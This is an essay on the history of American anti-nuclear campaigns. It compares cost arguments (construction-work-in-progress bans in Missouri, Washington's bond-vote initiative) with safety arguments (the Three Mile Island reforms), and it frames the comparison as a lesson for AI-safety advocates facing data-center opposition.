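# Cost and safety arguments in anti-nuclear campaigns, and what they suggest for AI safety

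## How American reactors were approved, paid for and opposed

Opposition to nuclear power in the United States was strongest in the 1970s and 1980s, when electricity companies had dozens of reactors under construction. Utilities bought four nuclear units in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that has licensed reactors since 1975. Many of the new designs were 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when operators had no experience with reactors above about 200 megawatts. By the early 1980s utilities had cancelled about half of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, according to *Nuclear plant cancellations*, an article in the journal *Energy*.

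Opponents of these plants gave three main reasons, and many campaigns used more than one. The cost argument is that a plant will raise electricity bills or leave customers paying for a bad investment. The siting argument is that the plant is in the wrong place, for example because nobody could evacuate the area. The safety argument is that the technology itself could cause a catastrophe. How well these arguments combine matters again because campaigns against AI data centers also cite electricity bills, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI have to decide whether to join them.

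### Two sets of regulators

Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year allowed private companies to build and own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose regulatory work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975. The licensing agency judged whether a plant was safe, not whether anyone needed its electricity or could afford it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) is usually cited for the division between federal and state authority. The federal government has complete control of radiological safety, while the states decide how much generating capacity they need, what kind, how to use the land and what customers pay.

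Federal law overrides state law in any field that Congress has reserved for the federal government, a rule lawyers call preemption. In 1969 Minnesota told a utility to keep a new plant's radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the state could not set stricter limits than the AEC's, according to *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a legal commentary. After that, anyone with a safety argument had to take it to the AEC.

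Opponents could challenge a reactor at two stages of licensing, because a utility needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating license to run it, and they could request a hearing on each. A citizen group or government admitted as a party became an intervenor and could cross-examine witnesses before a board that normally consisted of a lawyer, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for intervenors, Hansell warned that the NRC had never refused a power plant a license. Intervenors could still expect closer scrutiny, since staff who know they will face cross-examination check their work, and they could expect publicity. Persistent intervenors in Oklahoma, for instance, drew attention to a discharge permit that would have let the Black Fox plant release radioactive material three miles upstream of a Tulsa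 suburb's water intake.

This forum has since shrunk. Applicants have been able to apply for a single combined license since 1989 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*), and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 set deadlines for some hearings (NRC policy statement, Federal Register, 2026).

Opponents took the cost argument to state utility commissions, which set electricity prices. Every state had one, and together they regulated about 84 percent of the power that large private utilities sold. A commission could not order a safer reactor, but it could refuse to let a company charge customers for the one it was building, which could end the project without any discussion of radiation. Opponents thus had a reason to express their fears as objections to cost. Supporters of nuclear power noticed this, and Reilly complained in *Global Benefits Versus Local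 Concerns*, a 1995 law review note, that a state could get around the federal judgment on safety by calling its objection economic.

Local governments had less power over reactors. The *Nuclear Regulatory Overview for State Legislatures* (2023) lists certain zoning and tax requirements that they can enforce, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, federal emergency-planning rules made their evacuation plans matter too. In some states, voters could also pass laws by ballot that neither the commission nor the legislature wanted.

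### Rate base and unfinished plants

A state commission sets a regulated utility's prices. It adds up what the company spends on fuel, wages, repairs and taxes, then adds an allowance for wear on its plants (depreciation) and a return for investors. That return is a percentage of the rate base, meaning the investments on which the commission lets the company earn. *Construction Work In Progress Issue Needs Improved Regulatory Response* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the example of a company with a rate base of $775 million and an authorized return of 11.3 percent. The company collects about $88 million a year for its investors from its customers, or ratepayers.

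Regulators traditionally admitted a plant to the rate base only when it was "used and useful", meaning it was serving customers. This caused little trouble while utilities had few plants under construction. But unfinished plants rose from 8.3 percent of large private utilities' net investment in 1967 to almost 25 percent in 1978, and lenders and shareholders expect a return before a plant opens as well as after. Regulators can let the utility charge customers for the return on construction work in progress (CWIP), the money already spent on a plant that is not yet running. Or they can leave CWIP out of the rate base, in which case the unpaid return accumulates and is added to the cost of the finished plant.

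A hypothetical plant costs $1 billion and takes eight years to build. The utility spends $125 million at the start of each year, and its investors require a return of 10 percent a year, called interest here for simplicity. Once open, the plant runs for 30 years. The example leaves out taxes.

| | Interest charged as it falls due (CWIP in the rate base) | Interest added to the price at the end |
|---|---|---|
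| Customers pay during construction | $450 million | nothing |
| Price of the plant on opening day | $1 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Customers pay in the first year of operation | $133 million | $210 million |
| Customers pay in total over 38 years | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Customers have paid if the utility cancels after six years | $262.5 million | nothing |
| Loss still to divide after that cancellation | $750 million | $1.06 billion |

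Paying early costs a billion dollars less in total over the life of the plant, but most of that saving only reflects the timing of the payments. At a 10 percent discount rate, the two streams of payments are worth exactly the same. A household that earns less than 10 percent on its savings does better by paying early, while one that has high-interest debt or moves away in year seven does worse.

Utilities had a better argument than the totals, which was that keeping construction work in progress (CWIP) out of the rate base made borrowing more expensive. *Three Utility Financing Issues* (Morrison and Flaherty, 1983), written for Congress, explains that without CWIP in the rate base, the accumulating interest appears in the accounts as income although no cash has arrived. Lenders discount such income, so the company's bond rating falls and its borrowing costs rise. GAO reported a 1978 case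 in which a federal analyst estimated that the Public Service Company of New Hampshire needed a return of 10.04 percent with CWIP in its rates and 11.01 percent without. GAO thought the dispute over CWIP partly missed the point, because if a utility really needed more money, a commission that could not use CWIP would have to raise rates some other way.

That reasoning assumes that the utility finishes the plant. The bottom two rows of the table cover the case where it does not, which was common by the 1980s. With CWIP excluded, customers have paid nothing after six years, and the commission can leave the whole $1.06 billion with the shareholders. With CWIP included, customers have already paid $262.5 million, and they lose it unless the commission orders a refund, whatever it decides about the rest. They receive no shares in return. *CWIP*, which Neufeld wrote two years after North Carolina's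 legislature authorized such charges, describes the consumer complaint that ratepayers become investors in the utility whether they like it or not.

The other complaint, which critics still make, was about incentives. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, three academics recently wrote that under CWIP "Cost overruns become profit opportunities rather than financial penalties." Their example was the Vogtle reactors in Georgia.

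A commission could divide the loss on a cancelled or overpriced plant by holding a prudence review, an inquiry into whether the utility had spent the money sensibly. Shareholders had to bear whatever the company had spent imprudently. Burns, in *Prudent Investment Test*, insisted that prudence is a quality of decisions, not of plants. A commission would therefore ask something like whether the managers should have stopped when demand forecasts fell, rather than whether the reactor turned out to be a mistake. Burns counted 42 significant state cases on prudence between 1974 and 1983, against nine in the 30 years before. Commissions often used such reviews in the 1980s to keep unreasonable costs off bills, and many of the largest costs they disallowed were for reactors, according to *Regulatory incentives and prudence reviews*, a trade journal article. Up to the early 1980s, though, ratepayers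 and taxpayers had borne the great majority of cancellation costs, *Nuclear plant cancellations* found.

### The objectors

Local residents were usually the first opponents of a reactor, and they objected to its location. Distance had been the traditional protection against a reactor accident. In the 1960s the AEC kept reactors out of city centers but grew more receptive to suburban sites, which saved utilities money on transmission lines, and it relied more on safety equipment for protection. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a contemporary account, says citizen groups had no respectable technical basis for claiming that a plant might suffer a catastrophic accident, so at early hearings they mostly argued about warm water killing fish and low-level radiation from normal operation. They made good progress on both issues, though this did not make a meltdown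 less likely. By 1971 most new plants on inland waterways had cooling systems, and the AEC had proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100.

Scientists supplied the technical knowledge that the residents lacked. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate, noticed that the public had thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He found allies in the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which had formed at MIT in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, and they filed their petition hours before the deadline. They learned from a Chicago group that was backing interventions around Lake Michigan that tests of the emergency core-cooling system in Idaho had gone wrong. This system has to flood the reactor with water if a pipe breaks, because otherwise the fuel melts from its own radioactive heat. In the Idaho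 model, steam pressure held back the emergency water and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. The result showed that the computer programs behind the design of real systems could not predict the outcome of a small test. It did not show that real systems would fail, because the model core was nine inches long, against twelve feet in a power reactor.

UCS took this to the press in July 1971, and two television networks carried the story that evening. Its scientists also calculated that a large release of radioactive gas could kill people up to 75 miles downwind. The AEC had meanwhile issued interim rules for cooling systems. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* maintains that every reactor already running or up for a license could meet them, but according to the NRC's history, some utilities reduced power to comply. National hearings followed, lasting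 135 days and filling more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the AEC's own scientists voiced doubts in them. The final rule made what the NRC's history calls small but important revisions. So the safety argument could win a federal rule without an argument about electricity bills, although the rule was modest and winning it took unusually good evidence.

Consumer groups could oppose a plant without taking a position on radiation. In 1979 the director of the U.S. Office of Consumer Affairs made their case against charging customers for construction work in progress (CWIP). According to GAO, the director argued that current customers might not be the ones who benefit, that utilities had overestimated demand, and that conservation could meet much of the growth. By then 33 state commissions allowed at least some CWIP in rates. Voters in two other states had banned it, and six legislatures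 had passed laws against it.

The direct-action alliances combined safety and cost arguments with others. The best known, the Clamshell Alliance, formed in 1976 after the federal government approved a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Police arrested 1,415 of its supporters on the site the following spring. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former staff member, lists the members' motives as radiation, accidents, construction cost, waste, nuclear weapons and the neglect of renewable energy. The alliance also campaigned against the rate increases meant to finance the plant.

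### What counts as a result

About half of all ordered capacity was cancelled, so a cancellation alone is little evidence that the campaign against a plant worked. Utilities postponed or cancelled some 235 power plants of all kinds in 1974 alone, partly because they had lowered their forecasts of demand and partly because they could not raise the money. Hansell gives the example of the Bailly plant, twenty miles from Chicago. Intervenors fought its construction permit and lost. The utility later abandoned the plant, after demand had weakened, costs had risen and doubts about the location had grown, and it is hard to say how much the intervenors contributed to this. Any claim that an argument "worked" therefore needs to consider demand, interest rates and the utility's own mistakes as other possible causes.

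Mixing cost and safety arguments helped a campaign if it won something that neither argument was winning alone. It diluted the safety argument if the campaign dropped its safety demand or accepted an outcome without it. Both can happen in one campaign, for instance when it stops a reactor over its price after giving up a demand for stricter federal rules.

A safeguard is a rule, law, office or committee with legal force that continues to limit risk or cost after the dispute that produced it. A cancelled plant does not qualify, since the utility can order another. A safeguard is durable if it has also survived pressure to remove it, which is the hardest condition to meet. For example, a state ban on charging customers for construction work in progress (CWIP) doesn't affect a utility that has no plans to build, so the ban can remain law for decades without being tested.

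## Missouri and Washington State: campaigns fought on cost

In two states, campaigners took the cost argument directly to voters and won. Missouri's voters banned charges for construction work in progress (CWIP) in 1976. Washington's voted in 1981 to require public agencies to hold an election before borrowing for a large power plant. Neither measure mentioned radiation or accidents.

### Missouri's 1976 initiative

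Union Electric, the St. Louis utility now called Ameren Missouri, began building the Callaway nuclear plant in 1975 and planned two identical reactors. KBIA's *Funding power plants was on the ballot 50 years ago* (2026) reports that the state's Public Service Commission let the company charge customers for construction work in progress on the $1.5 billion project, and within a year gave two other utilities similar permission. Alberta Slavin, a cofounder of the Utility Consumers Council of Missouri, called the customers "involuntary investors" and told the commission that if they were to finance the plant, they should receive the same stocks and bonds as the company's other investors.

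Slavin and the council started the initiative. David Newburger, a young law professor in St. Louis, wrote the text with his students, and a group called Citizens for Reformed Electric Rates put it on the ballot as Proposition 1. It banned any charge based on the cost of building, owning or financing an electric facility before it was in service, and gave utilities 90 days to end existing ones. It covered coal plants as well as reactors. Voters passed it by 1,132,664 to 663,486, or 63 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri 1976 ballot measures*.

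Union Electric's president said the ban would make new plants harder and more expensive to build, and company officials said the campaign was a front for attacking nuclear power. They had some grounds for this, since the Utility Consumers Council also challenged the commission's approval of the Callaway reactors in court. Newburger was among its lawyers, and it lost in *State ex rel. Utility Consumers Council of Missouri v. Public Service Commission* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1978). The St. Louis Beacon's *Do away with CWIP restrictions* (2009), a commentary in favor of repeal, called the initiative an attempt by anti-nuclear activists to stop the first reactor, but said voters had more likely wanted lower bills. Newburger remembers the campaign as being about inflation and rising rates. Both accounts could be true, since anyone who thought the reactors unnecessary would also have objected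 to paying for them early.

In 1980 Missouri also voted on Proposition 11, a measure closer to the safety argument. It would have stopped nuclear plants from operating until the federal government had approved permanent storage sites for their waste and the owners had posted a bond for the cost of dismantling them. It lost by 61 percent to 39, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Proposition 11, Prohibit Nuclear Power Plants Initiative (1980)*, although the Three Mile Island accident had happened the year before. The cost measure did 24 points better than the waste measure. Some of the gap probably reflects what each measure would have cost voters, since the 1976 measure offered lower bills within three months, while the 1980 one could have idled a plant that the utility had been building for five years.

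### What became of the two reactors

Union Electric cancelled the second reactor, Callaway II, in October 1981. It cited weaker demand, inflation, the ban on charging for construction work in progress, and the closer scrutiny and higher costs that followed Three Mile Island. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *State ex rel. Union Electric Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1988) lists these reasons without ranking them. Proposition 1 applied equally to Callaway I, which the company finished, so the ban alone cannot explain the cancellation. Gregory Palast, an expert witness in the case, testified that the company had put off the decision from 1977 to 1980 and cancelled in the last year it could move some of the second reactor's costs into the accounts of the first.

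The utility then asked customers to repay the $106 million it had spent on Callaway II on Missouri's behalf. The commission had earlier let the utility recover the cost of two cancelled coal units over five years, but in 1983 it refused this request because it read Proposition 1 as forbidding any recovery. The state's supreme court overruled the commission in 1985, holding that the law did not prohibit a utility from recovering what it had spent on a cancelled plant. The commission refused again in 1986, this time using its general discretion. It reasoned that investors had already earned returns that reflected the risk of cancellation and were benefiting from the completed reactor. The appeals court upheld that decision in 1988.

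Shareholders therefore bore the whole loss, at a time when ratepayers and taxpayers bore most cancellation costs. Repaying shareholders would have raised rates by about 10 percent for one year. The ban was no longer the legal basis for sparing customers this increase, but it had kept them from paying in advance, so nobody had to win a refund.

Missouri's ban on charging customers for unfinished plants did not spare them the cost of Callaway I. The reactor entered service in December 1984, and Union Electric asked to add $2.4 billion to its rate base. The Missouri Public Service Commission cut the request by $384 million, but its *Report and Order on Remand* still puts the rate increase at about 45 percent if customers had paid it all at once. The commission spread the increase over eight years, which brought the total to 66 percent. Supporters of early charges were right that bills jump when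 a utility finishes an expensive plant that customers have paid nothing toward.

### How Missouri opened the ban in 2025

The ban later survived pressure from a utility that wanted to build. In 2008 Ameren was planning another reactor at Callaway for $6 billion, as much as the company was worth. Its president said of the ban, "We could not build it unless that was repealed," according to Missourinet's *Ameren says no new nuke plant as long as CWIP exists* (2008). A repeal effort failed in 2009. When Ameren tried again a few years later, environmentalists defended the law in the same terms as the 1976 campaign. The Sierra Club's *This CWIP Is Not Funny* (2013) argued that the reactor would probably cost at least $9 billion and that shareholders should carry the risk.

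Ameren did not build it. Michael Sykuta, an energy economist quoted by KBIA, blames the ban. Geoff Marke, chief economist at the state office that represents utility customers, disagreed in a memo, writing that the law "is not preventing nuclear from moving forward", as reported in St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri commission wants legislators scrap nuclear plant funding law*. Either way, Missourians avoided what happened in South Carolina, where customers paid about $2 billion for the VC Summer reactors before the owners abandoned them.

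In March 2025 the Missouri House passed Senate Bill 4 by 96 to 44. It was supported by 76 Republicans and 20 Democrats and opposed by 23 Republicans and 21 Democrats (Keller 2025, *Bill repealing Missouri law limiting utility charges heads to Gov. Mike Kehoe*). The governor signed it on April 9. The original ban remains in the state code, with an exception for new gas-fired plants. The commission decides how much construction spending a utility may charge for, up to the plant's estimated cost and only for spending within the estimated construction period. The exception expires at the end of 2035 unless the commission extends it to 2045, according to Counsel Stack's *Charges based on nonoperational property of electrical corporation prohibited*.

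Another part of the bill may let utilities charge customers for reactors before they are finished. Utilities must now file long-term plans for meeting demand, and in some circumstances a company may charge for construction work in progress on any plant that the commission approves through that process. Supporters said that no utility would use this for a reactor, since it would have to finish the reactor by 2035. But the official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *SS#2 SB 4*, attaches the 2035 date to the gas exception and gives no date for plants approved through the planning process. Opponents of a reactor could argue that the surviving ban names gas as its only exception. Legislators were still fighting over early charges for nuclear plants in 2026. That October, the state's new energy plan put nuclear power first among its priorities, according to *Nuclear power tops energy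 priorities in new state plan* (Schleis, 2026).

A utility that does not finish its plant must refund the new charges with interest, according to *Kehoe signs law likely to increase utilities' profits, Missourians' utility bills*, a critical account by the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog. An Ameren executive said that customers could also recover costs the company had incurred imprudently. These refunds would remove the worst feature of early charges, but only if the commission enforces them, and its chair had testified in favor of the charges.

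Rising demand for electricity was the main public argument for the change. *Governor Kehoe Signs SB 4 into Law* (Missouri Governor's Office, 2025) presented the bill as a response to "skyrocketing energy demand". The House sponsor said that without it utilities would have to buy power from other states at peak prices, so anyone who cared about electricity bills should vote for it. The Consumers Council of Missouri, successor to Slavin's group, expected the law to add at least $1,115 a year to a household's bills. Critics also doubted the claims about demand, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri just passed a major utility bill. Here are 9 changes explained*. By September 2026 Ameren was calling data centers the main cause of its growth in demand, as Grumke (2026) reported in *Data centers drive huge power plant buildout in Ameren Missouri 20-year plan*. The company wants to build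 gas plants in response, according to Walton's *Ameren Missouri files 20-year plan with 10.6 GW of gas additions* (2026).

Demand is only part of the explanation. The utilities lobbied hard and had given more than $400,000 to the governor's election campaign, and because the exception was for gas, legislators could vote for it without endorsing a reactor. But the utilities had also wanted repeal in 2009, when demand forecasts were much lower. Because the case for the law rested on the price of electricity, the law was vulnerable to the argument that repeal would make electricity cheaper.

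The ban was also only a statute, and Missouri's legislature can change a statute by an ordinary vote even when citizens wrote it. The Consumers Council now wants the ban in the state constitution. Two lawmakers proposed putting such an amendment on the ballot in the spring of 2026, without success.

### Washington's vote on borrowing

The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) was a joint agency of 19 public utility districts and four municipalities. It had no shareholders, so its electricity customers or lenders would bear any losses. In the 1960s the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams, predicted that the dams would soon fall short of demand. WPPSS agreed to build three reactors, and Bonneville agreed to pay for them through its own rates whether or not they produced electricity. WPPSS then started two more, plants 4 and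 5, without Bonneville's backing.

The estimated cost of the five plants rose from about $4 billion to $24 billion by 1981. A group called Don't Bankrupt Washington, chaired by Steve Zemke, responded with Initiative 394, which prohibited a public agency from selling bonds for a power plant of more than 250 megawatts until the agency's voters had approved the amount. It also required an independent study of the plant's cost-effectiveness before the election. In the Washington Secretary of State's *Official Voters Pamphlet* (1981), supporters wrote about contractors, overruns and accountability, and opponents wrote about power shortages, lost jobs and the expense of holding elections. Neither side mentioned accidents or radiation. This probably made it easier to recruit people who did not object to nuclear power. The presidents of a machinists' union and a retail clerks' union advised the Yes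 side, while an official of the state building trades council advised the No side. The measure passed with 58 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Voter Approval for Energy Project Bonds, Initiative 394 (1981)*.

The sponsors of Initiative 394 wrote it to cover reactors already under construction if their costs had risen above 200 percent of the first estimate. Banks acting for the bondholders sued, and so did the federal government on Bonneville's behalf. In *Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company of Chicago v. Washington* (1983), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the state could not apply the initiative to the three plants that Bonneville was backing. The U.S. Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and WPPSS had promised to sell the bonds needed to finish these plants, which the initiative let voters refuse for any reason.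 Initiative 394 could still apply to future projects.

The judges gave the state's reasons less weight because the state was trying to escape its own financial promises. They also stressed that "considerations of health and safety did not give rise to the Initiative". A safety purpose might have earned the state more deference on that question, but campaigners using state law to stop a half-built reactor would then have faced a different objection, because only the federal government may regulate radiological safety.

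Plants 4 and 5 failed for reasons that mostly predate the vote. *WPPSS* (1981), a bond analysts' report from that July, already called the agency's ability to raise more money for them "highly questionable" without new commitments. WPPSS terminated both in January 1982, six months before Initiative 394 took effect. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's participating utilities had never had the authority to sign the contracts behind the bonds. WPPSS then defaulted on $2.25 billion (Martorelli 2022, in the magazine *Financial History*) that it had borrowed for 88 utilities. It was the largest municipal bond default the country had seen. The campaign may have made lenders more nervous, but a fivefold rise in costs would have made them nervous anyway.

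Bondholders took the loss on plants 4 and 5. Bonneville's customers kept paying for the other three, only one of which WPPSS finished. Zemke and two allies wrote in *WPPSS, there they go again* (The Seattle Times, 2002) that the debacle had raised Bonneville's rates by 600 percent.

The voting requirement is still law but has had little use. Zemke and the others, writing in 2002 against a bill to weaken it, acknowledged that it was untested because the state had needed few large power plants since 1981. The legislature only raised the threshold from 250 to 350 megawatts, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report SSB 5292* (2002). A later bill, the Washington State Legislature's *SB 6256*, proposed to exempt small modular reactors, which are factory-built and much smaller than the plants of the 1970s.

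WPPSS, now named Energy Northwest, plans up to 12 such reactors beside its one working plant. *Washington nuclear comeback gains steam* (Axios, 2026) puts the combined output of the first four at about 320 megawatts, which is just under the threshold. They would stand on the site of the half-built plant 1, and Amazon, which wants electricity for data centers, is providing $334 million to study them (My Edmonds News, 2026). There is no sign that anyone chose the size to avoid an election. Private funding could make a vote unnecessary anyway, since the law covers only bonds sold by public agencies. The full 960-megawatt project might still need a vote if public bonds paid for it and the state counted the reactors as a single plant.

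### Consumer advocates

The ratepayer politics of these years also led to permanent institutions. Most states now have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents customers in rate cases, where a utility can afford far more lawyers and accountants than a household can. In 1983 the Illinois legislature took another approach and created the Citizens Utility Board, a nonprofit funded by member contributions that has a legal right to intervene in rate cases.

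Missouri's advocate, the Office of the Public Counsel, took part in the main disputes over Callaway. It opposed charging customers for Callaway II, and the commission ruled in its favor in the final order. The office was not solely responsible for that result, because a student-founded consumer group argued for the same outcome and the commission relied largely on its own view that shareholders had already been compensated for the risk. Years later, the office's economist defended the 1976 ban when the commission wanted legislators to repeal it.

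Senate Bill 4, which weakened the ban, also strengthened the Office of the Public Counsel. Utilities must now pay up to 0.057 percent of their revenue in the state into a fund for the office. The bill also requires separate rates for very large new customers, in most cases those with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, so that other customers do not pay for serving them. Sen. Tracy McCreery, a Democrat who negotiated some of the bill's consumer protections, said that nothing she had won would offset its effect on customers' bills. But a funded office can contest each new charge as it comes up, whereas the ban's defenders had to win in the legislature every time.

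### Whether any of this made a reactor safer

Neither initiative changed the design, staffing or inspection of a reactor, and none of the new offices could order such changes. The reactors that Missouri and Washington finished ran under the same federal rules as reactors in other states. Neither initiative contained a safety demand, so the campaigns did not dilute one.

The simplest argument that these campaigns improved safety is that a reactor that is never built cannot melt down. Proposition 1 was one of the reasons Union Electric gave for cancelling Callaway II, and it may have kept Ameren from building another reactor after 2008. Building fewer reactors reduced the risk to people living nearby, though the plants that supplied the electricity instead may have caused pollution. Proposition 1 added no protection at the reactor that did open.

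The campaigns may also have helped the owners run the reactors they completed. Palast testified that dropping Callaway II would leave Union Electric with more than three times the cash it needed for construction, and its credit rating did rise, from BBB- to A-. A company in that position can more easily pay for repairs and training than one struggling to finish two reactors at once. In 1982, a few months after the vote, the Washington legislature required agencies like WPPSS to add outside members to their executive boards, and the Ninth Circuit cited this as another way of making WPPSS accountable. Better oversight of spending could well have improved how WPPSS ran the one reactor it completed.

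This argument is plausible, but it rests on inference, and the ban on charging for unfinished plants also created an incentive that worked against safety. A utility that cannot charge for an unfinished plant earns nothing from it until it opens, so it has a reason to hurry the last stages of construction, when crews are testing the equipment. Only the federal regulator was there to stop that haste from making the reactor less safe. The effect of safety requirements on cost is easier to document. Union Electric, for example, listed the stricter federal requirements after Three Mile Island among its reasons for cancelling Callaway II.

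## Three Mile Island: safety rules won after an accident

The largest changes to American reactor safety came in 1979 and 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the people who argued for them said little about electricity bills.

### The accident

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Other instruments led them to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half the core melted.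 The small amount of radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. On March 30, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area, most on their own initiative.

### What the Kemeny Commission recommended

President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It blamed "people-related problems" more than equipment (*Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, Physics Today). The operators were poorly trained, their instruments misled them, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had passed on the lessons of an earlier incident. The commission made dozens of recommendations (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), and the government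 and the industry adopted some of them.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator | Carter kept the five but replaced the chairman, and a 1980 reorganization gave the chairman more power in emergencies |
| Strengthen the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts | The committee kept its advisory role but did not get the proposed right to intervene in license hearings |
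| Have the industry set and enforce its own standards of excellence | Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
| License a new plant only if federal emergency officials have approved the state's plan | The NRC required emergency plans in 1980 but kept the final decision for itself |

The NRC stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year while it decided what to require. It told utilities to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Utilities also had to put an adviser with engineering training on each shift, review the layout of their control rooms, and rewrite their emergency procedures. These requirements applied to both running and new reactors. The NRC also set up an office to study incidents at operating plants.

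Opponents of nuclear power wanted a moratorium on new reactors. The commission did not recommend one, and in November 1979 the House of Representatives voted down a six-month halt to construction permits.

Utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, and they had begun planning it before the commission reported. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and reports the results to the company's chief executive. The utilities had a financial reason to cooperate, since the accident had nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and another accident at any plant could have closed all their reactors. INPO has no legal power, so it does not count as a safeguard in the sense used here, and it keeps its inspection reports confidential.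 It has still lasted more than 45 years, and the industry's insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums.

### The 1980 emergency-planning rule

Before the accident, the NRC required a utility to plan for the effects of a release only within a "low population zone" around the plant. At Three Mile Island this zone had a radius of two miles. Some of the written plans there classified accidents under different systems, and nobody had coordinated the plans.

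The NRC's August 1980 rule set two much larger zones. Within about 10 miles, people could inhale radioactive material or receive a dose from a passing cloud, so officials had to be ready to tell them to shelter or leave. Within about 50 miles, the main danger was contaminated food, milk and water, and officials had to be ready to test these and keep them off the market.

The utility had to classify an emergency by its severity and notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring it. It also had to provide sirens or another way to alert nearly everyone in the inner zone within about 15 minutes, estimate how long an evacuation would take, and recommend what the public should do. The governments decided what the public should do and carried out the decision. Local police would direct traffic, and counties would open shelters and find buses for people without cars.

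Carter transferred the lead federal role in emergency planning outside the plant from the NRC to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), according to a Union of Concerned Scientists fact sheet (2019). FEMA judged the state and local plans, and the NRC considered its findings when deciding whether to license a plant. To grant a license, the NRC had to find "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken". The utility and the state and local governments had to rehearse the plan together before the plant reached full power and regularly afterwards. If the plan for an operating plant had serious defects, the utility had four months to correct them before the NRC considered a shutdown.

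The rule let counties obstruct a plant because it relied on powers that utilities lack, such as closing roads and ordering people out of their homes. If a county refused to write a plan or take part in the exercise, FEMA had no local plan to approve, and the utility struggled to show that anyone would carry out an evacuation. State and local governments had had almost no say over radiological safety since the 1971 Minnesota decision, but a county board could now hold up a finished reactor without claiming any authority over its design.

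The NRC had not meant to give counties a veto. Its rule let a utility argue that a defect in emergency planning was unimportant or that the utility had compensated for it, and in 1980 Congress allowed the NRC to accept a utility's own plan where a state or county had none. But neither the rule nor the law specified how a utility's employees would do the work of the police. That question became urgent when Suffolk County, New York, refused to plan for the Shoreham reactor and Massachusetts refused to plan for Seabrook, just across its border.

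### How Washington narrowed the rule in 1987 and 1988

In November 1987 the NRC changed the rule to deal with such refusals. It would judge the utility's own plan and presume that in a real emergency state and local officials would do their best to protect people and would generally follow that plan. The NRC called this "realism". A sheriff is unlikely to do nothing during a meltdown because the county had opposed the plant. But even well-meaning officials might carry out the plan badly if they had never practiced it, which is why the exercises exist. Massachusetts and others sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1988.

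That November President Reagan signed an executive order that filled part of the gap. It directed FEMA to help utilities plan for emergencies where governments would not, and federal agencies to be ready to take over the response if state or local officials failed to act.

After these changes a county could still argue in a hearing that the utility's plan would not work, but it could no longer block a plant's license just by refusing to take part. The federal government had removed this source of leverage for local opponents but kept the 1980 requirements that protected people during an accident, including the zones, the sirens and the exercises.

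### The movement and the accident

Opponents of nuclear power had raised evacuation before the 1979 accident and lost. Critics of the second Three Mile Island reactor told its licensing board that the evacuation plans were inadequate, but the board accepted them. In 1977 opponents of Seabrook wanted the utility to plan for people on nearby beaches, but an NRC appeal board ruled that the regulations required no plan beyond the low population zone. That defeat helped lead the NRC to propose in 1978 that its licensing boards be allowed to consider areas beyond the zone.

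Government officials were moving in the same direction. The 10-mile zone came from a study that federal agencies finished in December 1978, three months before the accident, as the NRC acknowledges in its current rulemaking. Two days after the accident, the GAO published a report it had already prepared, which recommended that new plants open only where state and local emergency plans were adequate. The main ideas in the 1980 rule therefore predated the accident, and some version of it might have passed anyway. It would probably have been weaker and taken longer, given how the NRC had treated the subject until then.

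The movement deserves less credit for the changes in equipment and training. Its best-known technical campaign, by the Union of Concerned Scientists in the early 1970s, was about whether emergency cooling would work after a large pipe broke. At Three Mile Island a small leak caused the damage, and the emergency pumps worked until the operators throttled them. The Kemeny Commission criticized the NRC for concentrating on large breaks and neglecting small ones, but many of the NRC's critics had also concentrated on large breaks.

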